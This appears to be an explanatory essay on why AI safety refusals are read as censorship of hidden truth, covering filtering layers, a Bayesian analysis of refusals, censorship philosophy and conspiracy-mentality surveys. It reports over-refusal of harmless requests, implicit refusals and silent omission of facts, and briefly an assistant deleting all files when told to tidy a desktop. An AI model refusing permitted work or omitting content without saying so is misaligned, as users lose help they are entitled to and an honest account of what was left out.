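# Why people read AI safety refusals as censorship of hidden truth, and what that costs alignment

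## What AI systems refuse, and three ways to read a refusal

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer most requests and decline some. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing enormous quantities of it. Without further training, a model tends to reproduce the abuse and dangerous advice in that text, so companies restrict what their models produce. "Safety filtering" covers everything a developer does to stop a model giving certain outputs, from choosing training data to running separate systems that check each answer. Developers present these restrictions mainly as protection against harm, but some people who encounter them believe that the model has a true answer and that somebody has decided the public should not have it.

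A refusal is a response in which a model declines all or part of a request because of a rule, not because it lacks the ability. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, if a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's personal phone number, ChatGPT should decline and may offer the office number instead. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition that includes cases where the model is unable to comply ("cannot") as well as cases where a rule forbids it ("should not"). Users can easily confuse the two, partly because chatbots often say "I can't help with that" when a rule forbids them to help. A user who has good reason to think the model could help may well take this as an excuse.

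Over-refusal means declining a request that was harmless or lawful and that the developer's own rules would allow. OpenAI gives the example of the prompt "legal insider trading". Company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares if they follow the regulator's rules, so a response that apologises and explains that insider trading is a crime breaks OpenAI's rules. One cause of over-refusal is that training a model to reject more harmful requests also leads it to reject harmless ones that use similar words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates this with "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

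### Where the filtering happens

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists four points at which developers can filter: the training data, the training of the model, the instructions placed before a conversation, and separate checking systems called guardrails. What the user sees depends a good deal on where the filtering happens.

Filtering of the training data comes first. The developers of Beam, a model documented in November 2026, used automated filters to remove sexual material and sensitive personal details from its training text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading labs do some basic version of this. Filters can also target dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers built a series of classifiers to remove documents containing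 proxy knowledge for biological threats, then tested whether the resulting model durably lacked that knowledge. When a user asks such a model about the missing subject, it may guess, give a thin answer, or admit that it does not know. None of these is a refusal in the sense above, because the model isn't withholding knowledge it has.

Developers have difficulty controlling exactly what such a gap leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists difficulties including high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. Unwanted passages also often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good text too. A gap can also appear without any decision by the developer. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work which found that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the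 mainland, but not when they write in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had already removed material from the Simplified Chinese text on which the models trained.

After this first phase, developers train the model further on examples of how it should and should not behave, often with human raters choosing between answers. Beam's developers trained one version of the model for capability and another for safety, then used both as teachers for the final model. The model writes the resulting refusals itself, and because it picks its words partly by chance, it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The model also does not always make clear that it is refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit non-compliance ("I won't write that") from implicit non-compliance, in which the user has to infer the refusal. For example, the model may give a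 remark about respecting every individual instead of the requested text.

Guardrails are separate programs, often language models themselves, that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. When one detects a violation, the user gets an error message or a fixed sentence. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. In 2024, they asked Microsoft's Copilot about the European and American elections, including questions an ordinary voter might ask. Copilot replied, "Looks like I can't respond to this topic," and referred them to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They concluded from the web page's code that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer that May.

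A company or public body that builds a service on somebody else's model can add its own rules through instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know these instructions exist. A possible example is the chatbot that the US government launched on the website America.gov on September 29, 2026. When people asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump lost but claims to have won, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It continued to contradict the president about inflation. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings,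 and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

Silent omission is harder to catch than any of these, since the user gets a fluent answer with something missing. Noels and colleagues call it "soft censorship", and their example is a description of Joseph Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. To detect it, they asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and looked for points that most models mentioned and one left out. This method misses any fact that every model omits, and it cannot distinguish deliberate omissions from accidental ones.

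Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules against hidden omission. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith count it as a fault if Claude gives a watered-down answer "without telling the user why". This differs from partial compliance, in which a model gives general information but openly leaves out details that someone could act on. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it must be open about declining. OpenAI goes further when local law forces an omission beyond the company's own limits, and requires the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Both documents describe intended behavior, and both companies concede that their models do not always live up to it.

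A user who meets a refusal rarely has any of this information and has to guess at the motive behind it. A fixed sentence suggests a guardrail and a varied one suggests training, but few people will ask a question often enough to notice. Stanusch and colleagues complain that companies keep their filtering decisions and datasets closed even to researchers.

### Three readings of the same refusal

One reading is that the refusal is meant to limit harm, because the developer judged that the risk of the answer injuring someone or seriously misleading people outweighed its usefulness. A second is that the company is being cautious to protect itself from lawsuits, regulators and bad headlines, whatever the benefit to the user. The third, the concealment reading, is that the refusal shows the withheld answer is true and deliberately hidden.

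The companies' own documents support the second reading, that a refusal protects the company. OpenAI's rulebook lists among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial, legal and reputational considerations, and they ask Claude to avoid certain jokes partly because they could embarrass Anthropic. A single refusal can serve both purposes, and the user can't tell from the message how much each one mattered.

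Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people have died from vaccines according to VAERS, and the chatbot declines to answer and suggests talking to a doctor. VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, is the US government's public database of reports about health problems that follow vaccination.

The case for reading this as a limit on harm rests on what the database contains. VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine was responsible. The CDC, the US public health agency that helps run VAERS, states in *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that the reports alone cannot settle whether a vaccine caused an event. They usually cannot show how common the event is either, because nobody knows how many people received the vaccine. According to the official guide to the VAERS data, American infants receive millions of vaccinations between two and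 six months of age, when the risk of seizures and sudden infant death is greatest, so some will die or fall ill shortly after a vaccination that had nothing to do with it. Answering a question about deaths "from vaccines" with only a count of reported deaths would therefore mislead, and might put some people off vaccination.

Someone inclined to the second reading would point out that this is an argument for giving the number with an explanation. On this view, the chatbot withholds the number because medical statistics on a contested subject are the sort of thing that leads to a complaint or a newspaper story, while sending the user to a doctor has no downside for the company.

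The concealment reading starts from undisputed facts. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026) explains that vaccines do injure some people, though rarely. It also quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who said in October 2026 that the government must listen to people who report such injuries and "not dismiss or gaslight them". To someone who believes that doctors and officials have dismissed these reports for years, a chatbot's refusal to give the number looks like another dismissal, and it is easy to conclude that the number must be damning. That conclusion is wrong here, because anyone can look the number up, and it is not a count of deaths caused by vaccines.

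The chatbot may also have refused by mistake. OpenAI promises people easy access to reliable safety-critical information, and Askell and Carlsmith list poor, overly cautious answers to medical questions among the things Anthropic does not want. A flat refusal would probably be an over-refusal under either company's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives helping people distinguish mistakes from intended behavior as a reason to publish such rules. The rules can only help people who know they exist, and the post adds that users also encounter monitoring and other layers around the model that the rules do not describe.

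### Censorship is one claim, truth another

Critics of a refusal often call it censorship, and whether they are right depends heavily on the definition. Noels and colleagues define censorship as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of certain outputs. That definition covers a refusal to explain bomb-making and comes close to covering safety filtering in general. In practice, Noels and colleagues don't even require that the act be deliberate, because outsiders often cannot establish intent. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, often influenced by outside rules or pressure. This narrower definition excludes the bomb-making refusal but might include the vaccine refusal.

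Neither definition mentions truth. Calling a refusal censorship is a claim about what a company or government did, and perhaps why. The concealment reading also claims that the withheld statement is true, which needs separate evidence. If a company blocked questions about VAERS for the worst political reasons, that would be censorship under both definitions, but the VAERS reports still wouldn't show that vaccines caused the deaths.

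The America.gov episode also shows that the two claims are separate, this time with an answer that was accurate. The answer that disappeared would be just as accurate if the change turned out to be a technical fault. People can confirm this from the official assessments of the election, which are on record, but the refusal itself is not evidence about the vote count. Suspicion of this kind is also not limited to one political camp, since here the president's critics have grounds for it.

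A refusal can withhold something true without being sinister. A working recipe for a nerve agent is accurate, and that is the reason to withhold it. When people object to concealment, they mean the narrower case in which people hide a truth because it is inconvenient for them.

### What alignment has to do with it

Alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend for them and stay within the limits people set, even when the systems are capable of doing otherwise. In a small example of failure from OpenAI, an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. Askell and Carlsmith worry about larger failures. They ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and could give a model harmful values that nobody intended.

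Refusals are a minor part of this work, but they are the part that the public meets. It seems plausible that people who take refusals for deceit will extend the suspicion to everything else that goes by the name of AI safety. If they do, four costs are possible:

1. **People leave for systems without safeguards.** OpenAI itself expects that businesses which put overly restrictive rules on their users will be "less competitive in an open market". The same logic could carry users from the large companies' chatbots to uncensored models, versions of openly released models that someone has altered so that they rarely refuse.
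2. **Accurate statements by models lose credibility.** As AI systems grow more capable, Askell and Carlsmith argue, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them about the world and about themselves. A person who thinks that a chatbot hides the truth on one subject may discount what it gets right on others.
3. **Safety work loses political support.** Trump has dismissed concerns about uncontrollable AI as a conspiracy to undermine American growth and hamper competition with China, The Straits Times reports. Those remarks were not about refusals. They do show that suspicion of AI safety already reaches the top of a government.
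4. **Developers loosen safeguards that matter.** Cutting back over-refusals is a gain, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents a revision of the company's rules in those terms, as a move towards "intellectual freedom" with the guardrails against real harm still in place. The danger is that pressure against refusals in general also wears down the ones that prevent serious harm. Outsiders may not notice when a safeguard weakens: Stanusch and colleagues found only by chance, on repeating their tests after three months, that Copilot was blocking about 30% of their English-language questions on the European election, down from 90%. Microsoft had given little explanation.

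## When a refusal is evidence that something is hidden

A refusal is evidence for a claim only if the chatbot is more likely to refuse when the claim is true than when it is false. That depends on the filter, which users cannot see, so two people with different opinions of the company can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same refusal.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for changing a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

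*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the claim, however suspicious it felt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, asks a chatbot about it and gets a refusal. They consider two kinds of filter that could be behind the refusal. A neutral filter is triggered by the topic, and blocks the question 60% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A truth-suppressing filter blocks it 90% of the time if the claim is true but only 30% of the time if it is false, because the filter's owner is happy for the chatbot to debunk a false claim. The likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of a refusal if the claim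 is true with the chance if it is false, is 1 for the neutral filter and 3 for the truth-suppressing one.

Someone who is unsure which filter is at work has to average the two, weighted by how likely each one is. If the truth-suppressing filter has a 10% chance of being the one at work, the chance of a refusal is 63% if the claim is true (nine tenths of 60% plus one tenth of 90%) and 57% if it is false. The ratio of 63 to 57 is about 1.11, so a refusal raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to about 10.9%.

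| Credence in the truth-suppressing filter | Chance of refusal if the claim is true | Chance of refusal if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 57% | 1.11 | 10.9% |
| 80% | 84% | 36% | 2.33 | 20.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |

The person with 10% credence that the filter suppresses the truth hardly changes their belief in the claim, while the person with 80% credence doubles theirs, and neither has made a mistake. But even someone certain that the filter suppresses the truth only gets to 25%, and should still think the claim is probably false. Concluding "They won't tell me, so it must be true" requires a much larger update. Moving from 10% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 81, which means the filter would have to refuse true claims 81 times as often as false ones.

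The refusal also bears on what to believe about the filter, and here the example has a slightly odd result. Because the claim is probably false, a truth-suppressing filter would probably have let the chatbot debunk it. Overall it would refuse only 36% of the time, against 60% for the neutral filter. The refusal should therefore make both people think a little better of the company: 80% credence in the truth-suppressing filter falls to about 71%, and 10% falls to about 6%. (The figures in the table already allow for this.)

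The same refusal has the opposite effect on someone who was 90% sure of the claim from the start. That person would expect the truth-suppressing filter to refuse 84% of the time, so the refusal raises their credence in such a filter from 80% to about 85%. People who were equally suspicious of the company can therefore end up with different levels of suspicion after a single refusal, because they disagreed about the claim.

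A filter can also be biased without suppressing the truth in this sense. A company that fears complaints from one political party might have its chatbot refuse anything that would offend that party, accurate or not. Critics could fairly call this censorship. But unless true accusations worried the company more than false ones, the chatbot would be about equally likely to refuse either, so its refusals would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

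Outsiders rarely know the real refusal rates, but they can estimate them by asking models about claims already known to be true or false. Audits of what models withhold can also give a rough base rate for judging whether a refusal hides something.

### When the withheld answer really is true

A refusal is clearest as evidence that something is hidden when the answer would be hazardous, like the nerve-agent recipe mentioned earlier. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi quotes the Victorian lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who pointed out that an opinion "may be suppressed because it is true". So people who read the refusal of a hazardous request as concealment are right that the answer is true and that the developer is deliberately withholding it.

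Refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent doesn't deceive the user. The developer says openly that it won't give such instructions and explains why. Nobody disputes that nerve agents exist or that some chemists can make them, so the refusal doesn't leave the user with a false belief about either. When a claim is contested, however, people disagree about whether it is true, and a refusal leaves that question unanswered.

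Even when the topic is hazardous, a refusal may reveal little about whether a particular recipe works. If a chatbot refused only the recipes that worked, people could use its refusals to find them. Developers therefore have good reason to make it refuse the whole category, including recipes that don't work.

In a milder example from cryptography, researchers at Anthropic reported in July 2026 that they had used one of the company's models to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack currently affects any system in production. If the same work had broken a cipher that banks rely on, the findings would have been just as true, but the case for withholding the details would have been much stronger.

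A company might try to stretch this reasoning to the vaccine question from the previous section by arguing that a raw count of reported deaths could put people off vaccination. But a recipe gives people the means to do something, whereas the count could do harm only by changing what they believe. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1972 that a government may not restrict speech merely because it leads people to false beliefs or persuades them that a harmful act is worth doing. As Joshi notes, this principle limits the state and leaves private censors largely untouched. Even so, the argument from hazards stops being straightforward when the harm would come from changing what people believe.

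### How power over evidence weakens it

Even if a refusal reveals almost nothing about one claim, the existence of the filter may affect how far people should trust the chatbot's other answers. The philosopher Keith Harris has developed an argument of this kind. His *Epistemic Domination* uses the term for a relationship in which one party can control the other's evidence, but not the reverse. Parents have this relationship with young children, but a couple who depend on each other for information do not, because the control is mutual. The controlling party need not have bad intentions, or even use the power.

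AI developers fit the definition fairly well. They choose the training data and the rules, and an ordinary user has no comparable influence over what the developer knows. But domination comes in degrees, and Harris observes in *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA) that today's wide choice of media greatly reduces the power of any one source. Someone who can check a chatbot's answer with a search engine is in a much better position than a citizen whose government controls all the news.

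The damage comes through what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that one's evidence supports one's belief. In John Pollock's standard example, a table looks red, which is good evidence that it is red until a friend mentions that a red light is shining on it. The table may still be red, but its appearance is no longer strong evidence of that.

The same can happen to expert agreement on social media, the case philosophers have worked out in most detail. Suppose most experts correctly think a certain drug is useless against a virus. A layperson can't assess the studies but can see that the experts agree, which is strong evidence because experts seldom converge on a falsehood. Then moderators start removing posts by the few experts who dissent. Although those posts are wrong, removing them means the layperson must also rely on the moderators' honesty and competence,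 since moderators could have produced the appearance of agreement whether or not the drug worked.

In another invented example, experts would appear unanimous without moderation 80% of the time if the drug is useless and 5% of the time if it works, a likelihood ratio of 16. If moderators might be removing dissent, the figures could be 95% and 40%, and the ratio drops to about 2.4. This can happen even if moderators have never removed an accurate post, as long as there is a realistic possibility that they would.

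But removing fabricated videos also makes the remaining ones better evidence of what happened. Whether moderation helps or hurts on balance depends on how reliable the moderators are and whether anyone can check their work.

People may also lose trust without doing any such calculation. According to Harris, simply realizing that somebody else controls their evidence can make people doubt whom to believe, even if those in control are well informed and mean well. There is some evidence of this from the pandemic. Harambam (2023) found that people labeled conspiracy theorists distrusted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 partly because of the suppression of dissent on social media. Experiments on redaction and censorship test this reaction more directly.

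People who trust the filter run the opposite risk. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers found the false headlines without warnings more credible than when no headlines carried them, a result known as the implied truth effect. The experiments tested labels on news headlines, so applying the result to chatbots is a plausible inference. If people know that a chatbot refuses to repeat medical falsehoods, they may give too much weight to the ones it fails to catch.

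Harris's argument applies to chatbots most strongly when someone asks what experts think about a disputed subject. The model condenses many sources into one answer, and the user can't see what it left out. Silent omission is worse than open refusal in this case, because a refusal at least shows where something is missing. The argument is much weaker when users can test the answer themselves, as they can with computer code.

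### How sure a censor has to be

Joshi considers the censor's position and argues that even knowing a claim is false isn't enough to justify suppressing the case for it. His example is an arrangement to meet at Applebee's. Knowing about the arrangement justifies driving there, but not switching off your phone so that no message about a change of plan can reach you. People are sometimes wrong about what they think they know, so they need to stay open to later evidence, which a censor in effect blocks for everyone.

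The censor's justification also weakens over time. Joshi uses John Stuart Mill's example of Newton's physics, which people in 1859 had excellent grounds for believing. If censors had banned all criticism of it that year, nobody today could be as confident in it as people were then, because the ban would explain the lack of counterevidence. Scientists would also have had little reason to look for counterevidence, and Einstein's theory of general relativity might never have appeared. To justify keeping a ban in place, a censor would have to predict that no important evidence will turn up later, which is very hard on complicated questions.

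A censor acting for the public's benefit must also assume that many people would draw the wrong conclusion from what they heard. Joshi doubts that people are generally so gullible, and suggests that experts can often warn them in advance about misleading evidence. For the vaccine question, that would mean giving the number with a warning that it could mislead.

A censor who suppresses a belief because it is harmful, rather than because it is false, has to be confident of the harm. Mill observed that people can dispute whether a belief is harmful just as they dispute the belief itself. Joshi adds that the harm may depend on circumstances, since a false belief that helps a country in wartime could hurt it in peacetime. He does not conclude that censorship is always wrong. He finds it easier to defend when its effects are local, when the subject is trivial, or when one side knows vastly more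 than the other, as a teacher does in a class of seven-year-olds.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on how many other sources people have. When one company's chatbot won't discuss a scientific dispute, researchers can still investigate and publish, and users can read the results elsewhere, so the effect is fairly limited. It would be broader if most people learned about the dispute through a few chatbots with similar rules, or if researchers came to depend on models that would help only one side.

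The point about decay applies more directly, because rules can outlast the evidence behind them. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of new data showing that the coronavirus came from a military laboratory, which would turn a conspiracy theory into a respectable hypothesis. A filter built on the older consensus would keep blocking the idea until somebody updated the filter.

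Joshi's argument does little to undermine refusals about weapons. The developer doesn't have to be sure that anything is false, only that the information would be dangerous, which is not hard to establish for a nerve agent. The argument counts much more strongly against refusing to discuss evidence in a live dispute about medicine or politics.

### When silence should count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume that a seller who reveals nothing about a product is selling the worst one on the market.

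Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers can prove the quality at no cost but cannot lie about it. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. Once they do, buyers expect an average of 2 from the silent sellers, so those with a 3 reveal it too. The average among the rest is then 1.5, so those with a 2 also reveal it. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer from the silence that their quality is 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

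In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the theory in a laboratory, where 324 people each played 45 rounds. In every round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender who sees a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

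Senders did report a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. Receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when they heard nothing. This was too high, and it made hiding a 2 profitable. Receivers did about as badly when the stakes were ten times higher. They learned to assume the worst only in sessions where they found out the true number after every round. Showing people after 45 rounds how often senders had hidden each number made no significant difference.

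People in this experiment were not suspicious enough of silence, whereas the concealment reading tends to make people too suspicious. But it would be a stretch to conclude that chatbot users are too trusting, because the receivers knew that the sender had the answer, had chosen to hide it and would gain from a high guess. A user who gets a refusal usually knows none of these things.

The theory fits best when the question is about the company itself. For example, an AI company knows whether its tests found that a new model deceives its users, could publish the evidence, and would benefit from a good result. If it says nothing when asked, its silence is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not proof. Jin and colleagues, reviewing earlier theories, note that a drug company may keep quiet about possible health risks because it fears lawsuits.

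The theory hardly applies to vaccine deaths. The AI company has no private information about them, and the VAERS reports are public, so there is no reason to read its silence as an attempt to hide a bad result. Users also do not normally find out what a chatbot would have said if it had not refused, so they lack the feedback that corrected people in the laboratory. A user who is too suspicious could easily stay that way.

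### Answers can mislead too

An argument about evidence can also support withholding. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy makes such an argument for no-platforming, the practice of denying people a chance to speak at a venue because of their views. He relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has formed a belief. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates £34 each and the other £36, the disagreement gives both a reason to doubt their arithmetic, although the prices on the menu haven't changed.

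An invitation to speak at a university is higher-order evidence that the speaker is worth listening to. If the speaker's view is false, this evidence is misleading. It is also hard to undo, because even after a brilliant rebuttal from the audience, the speaker keeps the prestige of the invitation. Organizers who have good reason to think a view is false therefore have some reason not to invite the speaker, apart from any harm the speech might do.

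In *Weighing the costs*, Peters and Nottelmann (2021) reply that turning speakers away creates higher-order evidence too, but against the university. It suggests that the university protects its beliefs from criticism, or that politics decided who could speak. They also question how reliably academics can tell which controversial views are false. They cite an analysis of 51 studies, with more than 18,000 participants, which found that liberals and conservatives are about equally prone to judge the same information more favorably when it suits their politics. Similar biases could affect the people who write a chatbot's rules or rate its answers.

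Levy accepts part of this objection. When a reader commented that excluded speakers use their exclusion to present themselves as dissident truth-tellers, Levy agreed that the risk was real and that these speakers could cite their exclusion as higher-order evidence for their views. He replied that the question of which danger is greater is partly empirical, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue.

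Levy's argument seems weaker for chatbots in most cases. He says that unselective venues such as YouTube confer no extra credibility, and a chatbot that will discuss almost anything is not very selective. A chatbot can also describe a false theory and explain what is wrong with it in the same answer, while a university gives a speaker credibility by inviting them. The argument is stronger against a chatbot that asserts a false claim in its own voice. It would also be stronger if a chatbot refused so often that people took its remaining answers as endorsements, much as readers did with the unlabeled headlines.

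### Theories that no answer could refute

A defender of the filter may object that some people would see a cover-up whatever the chatbot did. They would take a refusal as hiding the truth and a denial as a lie the company had ordered. Cardiff University's account of conspiracy theories explains how. A theory may use a conspiracy to explain an event, as historians do with the assassination of Julius Caesar. It may also use one to explain away the evidence against the theory, as when believers in a flat Earth say that conspirators faked the photographs from space.

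The philosopher Brian Keeley has observed that as such a conspiracy theory ages, apparent refutations accumulate and believers have to attribute each one to the conspirators. *Contrarian Conspiracy Theories and Higher-Order Evidence* (Barker, 2022) lists this among several features that make a theory hard to believe rationally.

Counting every response as support for a claim violates Bayes' rule. If a refusal makes the claim more probable, an answer must make it less probable. The person in the earlier example had 80% credence in the truth-suppressing filter. If the chatbot had answered, that person's belief in the claim should have fallen from 10% to about 2.7%, because such a filter seldom lets a true claim through. Someone whose belief would not have fallen after an answer cannot consistently treat the refusal as evidence for the claim.

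The believer can assume instead that the company makes its chatbot lie. That is consistent, but then a denial is weak evidence either way. A refusal is weak evidence too, because a company willing to lie has less need to refuse. And a claim combined with a cover-up can never be more probable than the claim alone.

None of this shows that people who suspect a cover-up are always irrational, and Harris (2018) argues in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?* that the standard criticisms don't show it either. Barker's test is whether experts whom the public has good reason to trust reject the theory. If they do, the believer needs a specific reason to set their judgment aside. A chatbot's refusal doesn't help with this test, because declining to discuss a theory isn't rejecting it on expert grounds.

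Barker's example of an authority that failed to deserve trust is the NSA, the American intelligence agency whose mass surveillance Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The agency knew more about its surveillance than anyone else, but it was also keeping the program secret, so its statements about the program were not reliable evidence. An AI company is in a somewhat similar position when people ask about faults in its models, and those people have good reason to want an answer from someone outside the company.

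## Who suspects AI companies of hiding things: evidence from surveys

How much a refusal changes someone's mind depends partly on what they already thought of the company. Psychologists measure two traits that could make people suspicious before a chatbot refuses them anything. Conspiracy mentality is a stable tendency to explain events by the secret plans of powerful groups. Epistemic mistrust is a general tendency to treat information from other people or institutions as unreliable or ill-intended. One American survey found that people high in conspiracy mentality like AI somewhat less than others, and a few studies have looked at why people suspect plots involving AI. All this work concerns AI in general or imaginary products, not refusals.

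### How psychologists measure conspiracy mentality

People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, even ones that contradict it. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, cite a study in which people who thought Princess Diana had faked her own death were also more likely to think she had been murdered. In another, people who believed well-known conspiracy theories were more likely to accept one about the energy drink Red Bull that psychologists had invented for the study.

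Asking about particular conspiracy theories works badly across countries, because a theory that is famous in one may be unknown in another. Bruder and colleagues therefore wrote five general statements and asked 7,673 volunteers how likely each was to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). About two thirds of the volunteers were in Germany. The table gives the average answers for each language version, with the statements slightly reworded.

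| Statement | German | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very important things happen that the public never hears about | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Politicians usually do not reveal their true motives | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Secret organizations greatly influence political decisions | 6.2 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

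The statement about what the public never hears is the closest to the idea that AI refusals hide the truth, and people who answered in German or English thought it 80% likely on average. Agreeing with it is weak evidence that someone is a conspiracy theorist. The statements about secret activities and secret organizations better distinguish high scorers from low scorers.

A high score isn't proof of poor judgment either. Respondents in all three languages agreed least with the statement about government monitoring. The paper came out in April 2013, shortly before Snowden's disclosures made that idea much more plausible.

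Scores are fairly stable. When people took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores had a correlation of 0.84, according to *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia*. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things are unrelated.)

Conspiracy mentality may be more a general tendency to distrust than an unusual way of reading evidence. *People with a higher conspiracy mentality have a general tendency to judge* (Ellwood, 2022) describes two experiments by the psychologists Marius Frenken and Roland Imhoff. In one, 280 people judged 65 computer-generated faces, each shown in a neutral, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy version. People high in conspiracy mentality trusted fewer faces of every kind, but they told the versions apart as well as others did. The same happened with photographs of real people, though the effects were small.

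If the same pattern holds for chatbots, people high in conspiracy mentality would start out thinking it more likely that a filter suppresses the truth. A refusal would then shift their beliefs more than other people's, as in the earlier example, even if everyone reasoned equally well. This is only a guess, because judging a stranger's face is very different from judging a software company.

### How psychologists measure epistemic mistrust

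The idea of epistemic mistrust comes from research on mental health, particularly on how a difficult childhood affects people's willingness to learn from others. In *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire of 15 statements, narrowed down from 60, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They tested it on 500 and then 705 adults, chosen to roughly match the British population in age, sex and ethnicity.

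The questionnaire scores trust, mistrust and credulity separately. People high in trust find information easier to accept from someone who knows them well, while those high in mistrust agree that people who put too much faith in what others tell them "are likely to get hurt". Credulity means accepting information too readily, and one statement used to measure it describes being "easily persuaded" by different people in turn.

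People who scored high on mistrust also tended to score high on credulity, with a correlation of 0.37 in the first analysis. Campbell and colleagues suggest that early adversity can leave people both suspicious and bad at recognizing a trustworthy source. Mistrust was somewhat higher among people who reported emotional neglect in childhood, with correlations of 0.32 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second. To the extent that a user's distrust of a chatbot comes from such experiences, it may have little to do with anything the developer has done.

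Conspiracy mentality is suspicion of powerful groups acting in secret, whereas mistrust applies to whoever is speaking, including a friend. Somebody could trust their friends and their doctor completely and still believe that secret organizations run the country. A user with a conspiracy mentality might wonder who ordered a chatbot's refusal, while a mistrustful user might doubt its answers as well.

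Mistrust of people may not carry over to chatbots. One statement in the questionnaire is about preferring to look things up on the internet instead of asking people, and someone who agrees with it may be wary of people but happy to ask a machine.

### Whether mistrustful people believe in conspiracies

People who were more mistrustful or more credulous also tended to score somewhat higher on conspiracy mentality in a survey of 705 British adults in June 2020. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* (Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores on a 12-item measure of conspiracy mentality had a correlation of 0.30 with mistrust and 0.23 with credulity. If mistrust and conspiracy mentality both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60% of people with above-average mistrust also have above-average conspiracy mentality, compared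 with 40% of everyone else.

*Epistemic trust, mentalizing and extremist attitudes in a German community sample* (Hauschild, Berning and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result from 566 German adults surveyed in February 2022. Conspiracy mentality, measured with Bruder's five statements, had a correlation of 0.32 with mistrust and 0.23 with credulity. The paper also cites a study by Brauner and colleagues in which mistrust fully accounted for the link between credulity and conspiracy mentality.

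The true correlation with mistrust could be stronger than these figures, because noisy measurement makes correlations look weaker. The German mistrust score came from only three statements, and people's answers to them were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.60, where researchers usually want at least 0.70). The standard correction for noise would raise the German figure from 0.32 to about 0.44. But the correction assumes that the statements measure a single trait, even if imprecisely, and *Replicability or revision?* reports problems with the German questionnaire's structure as well as its reliability.

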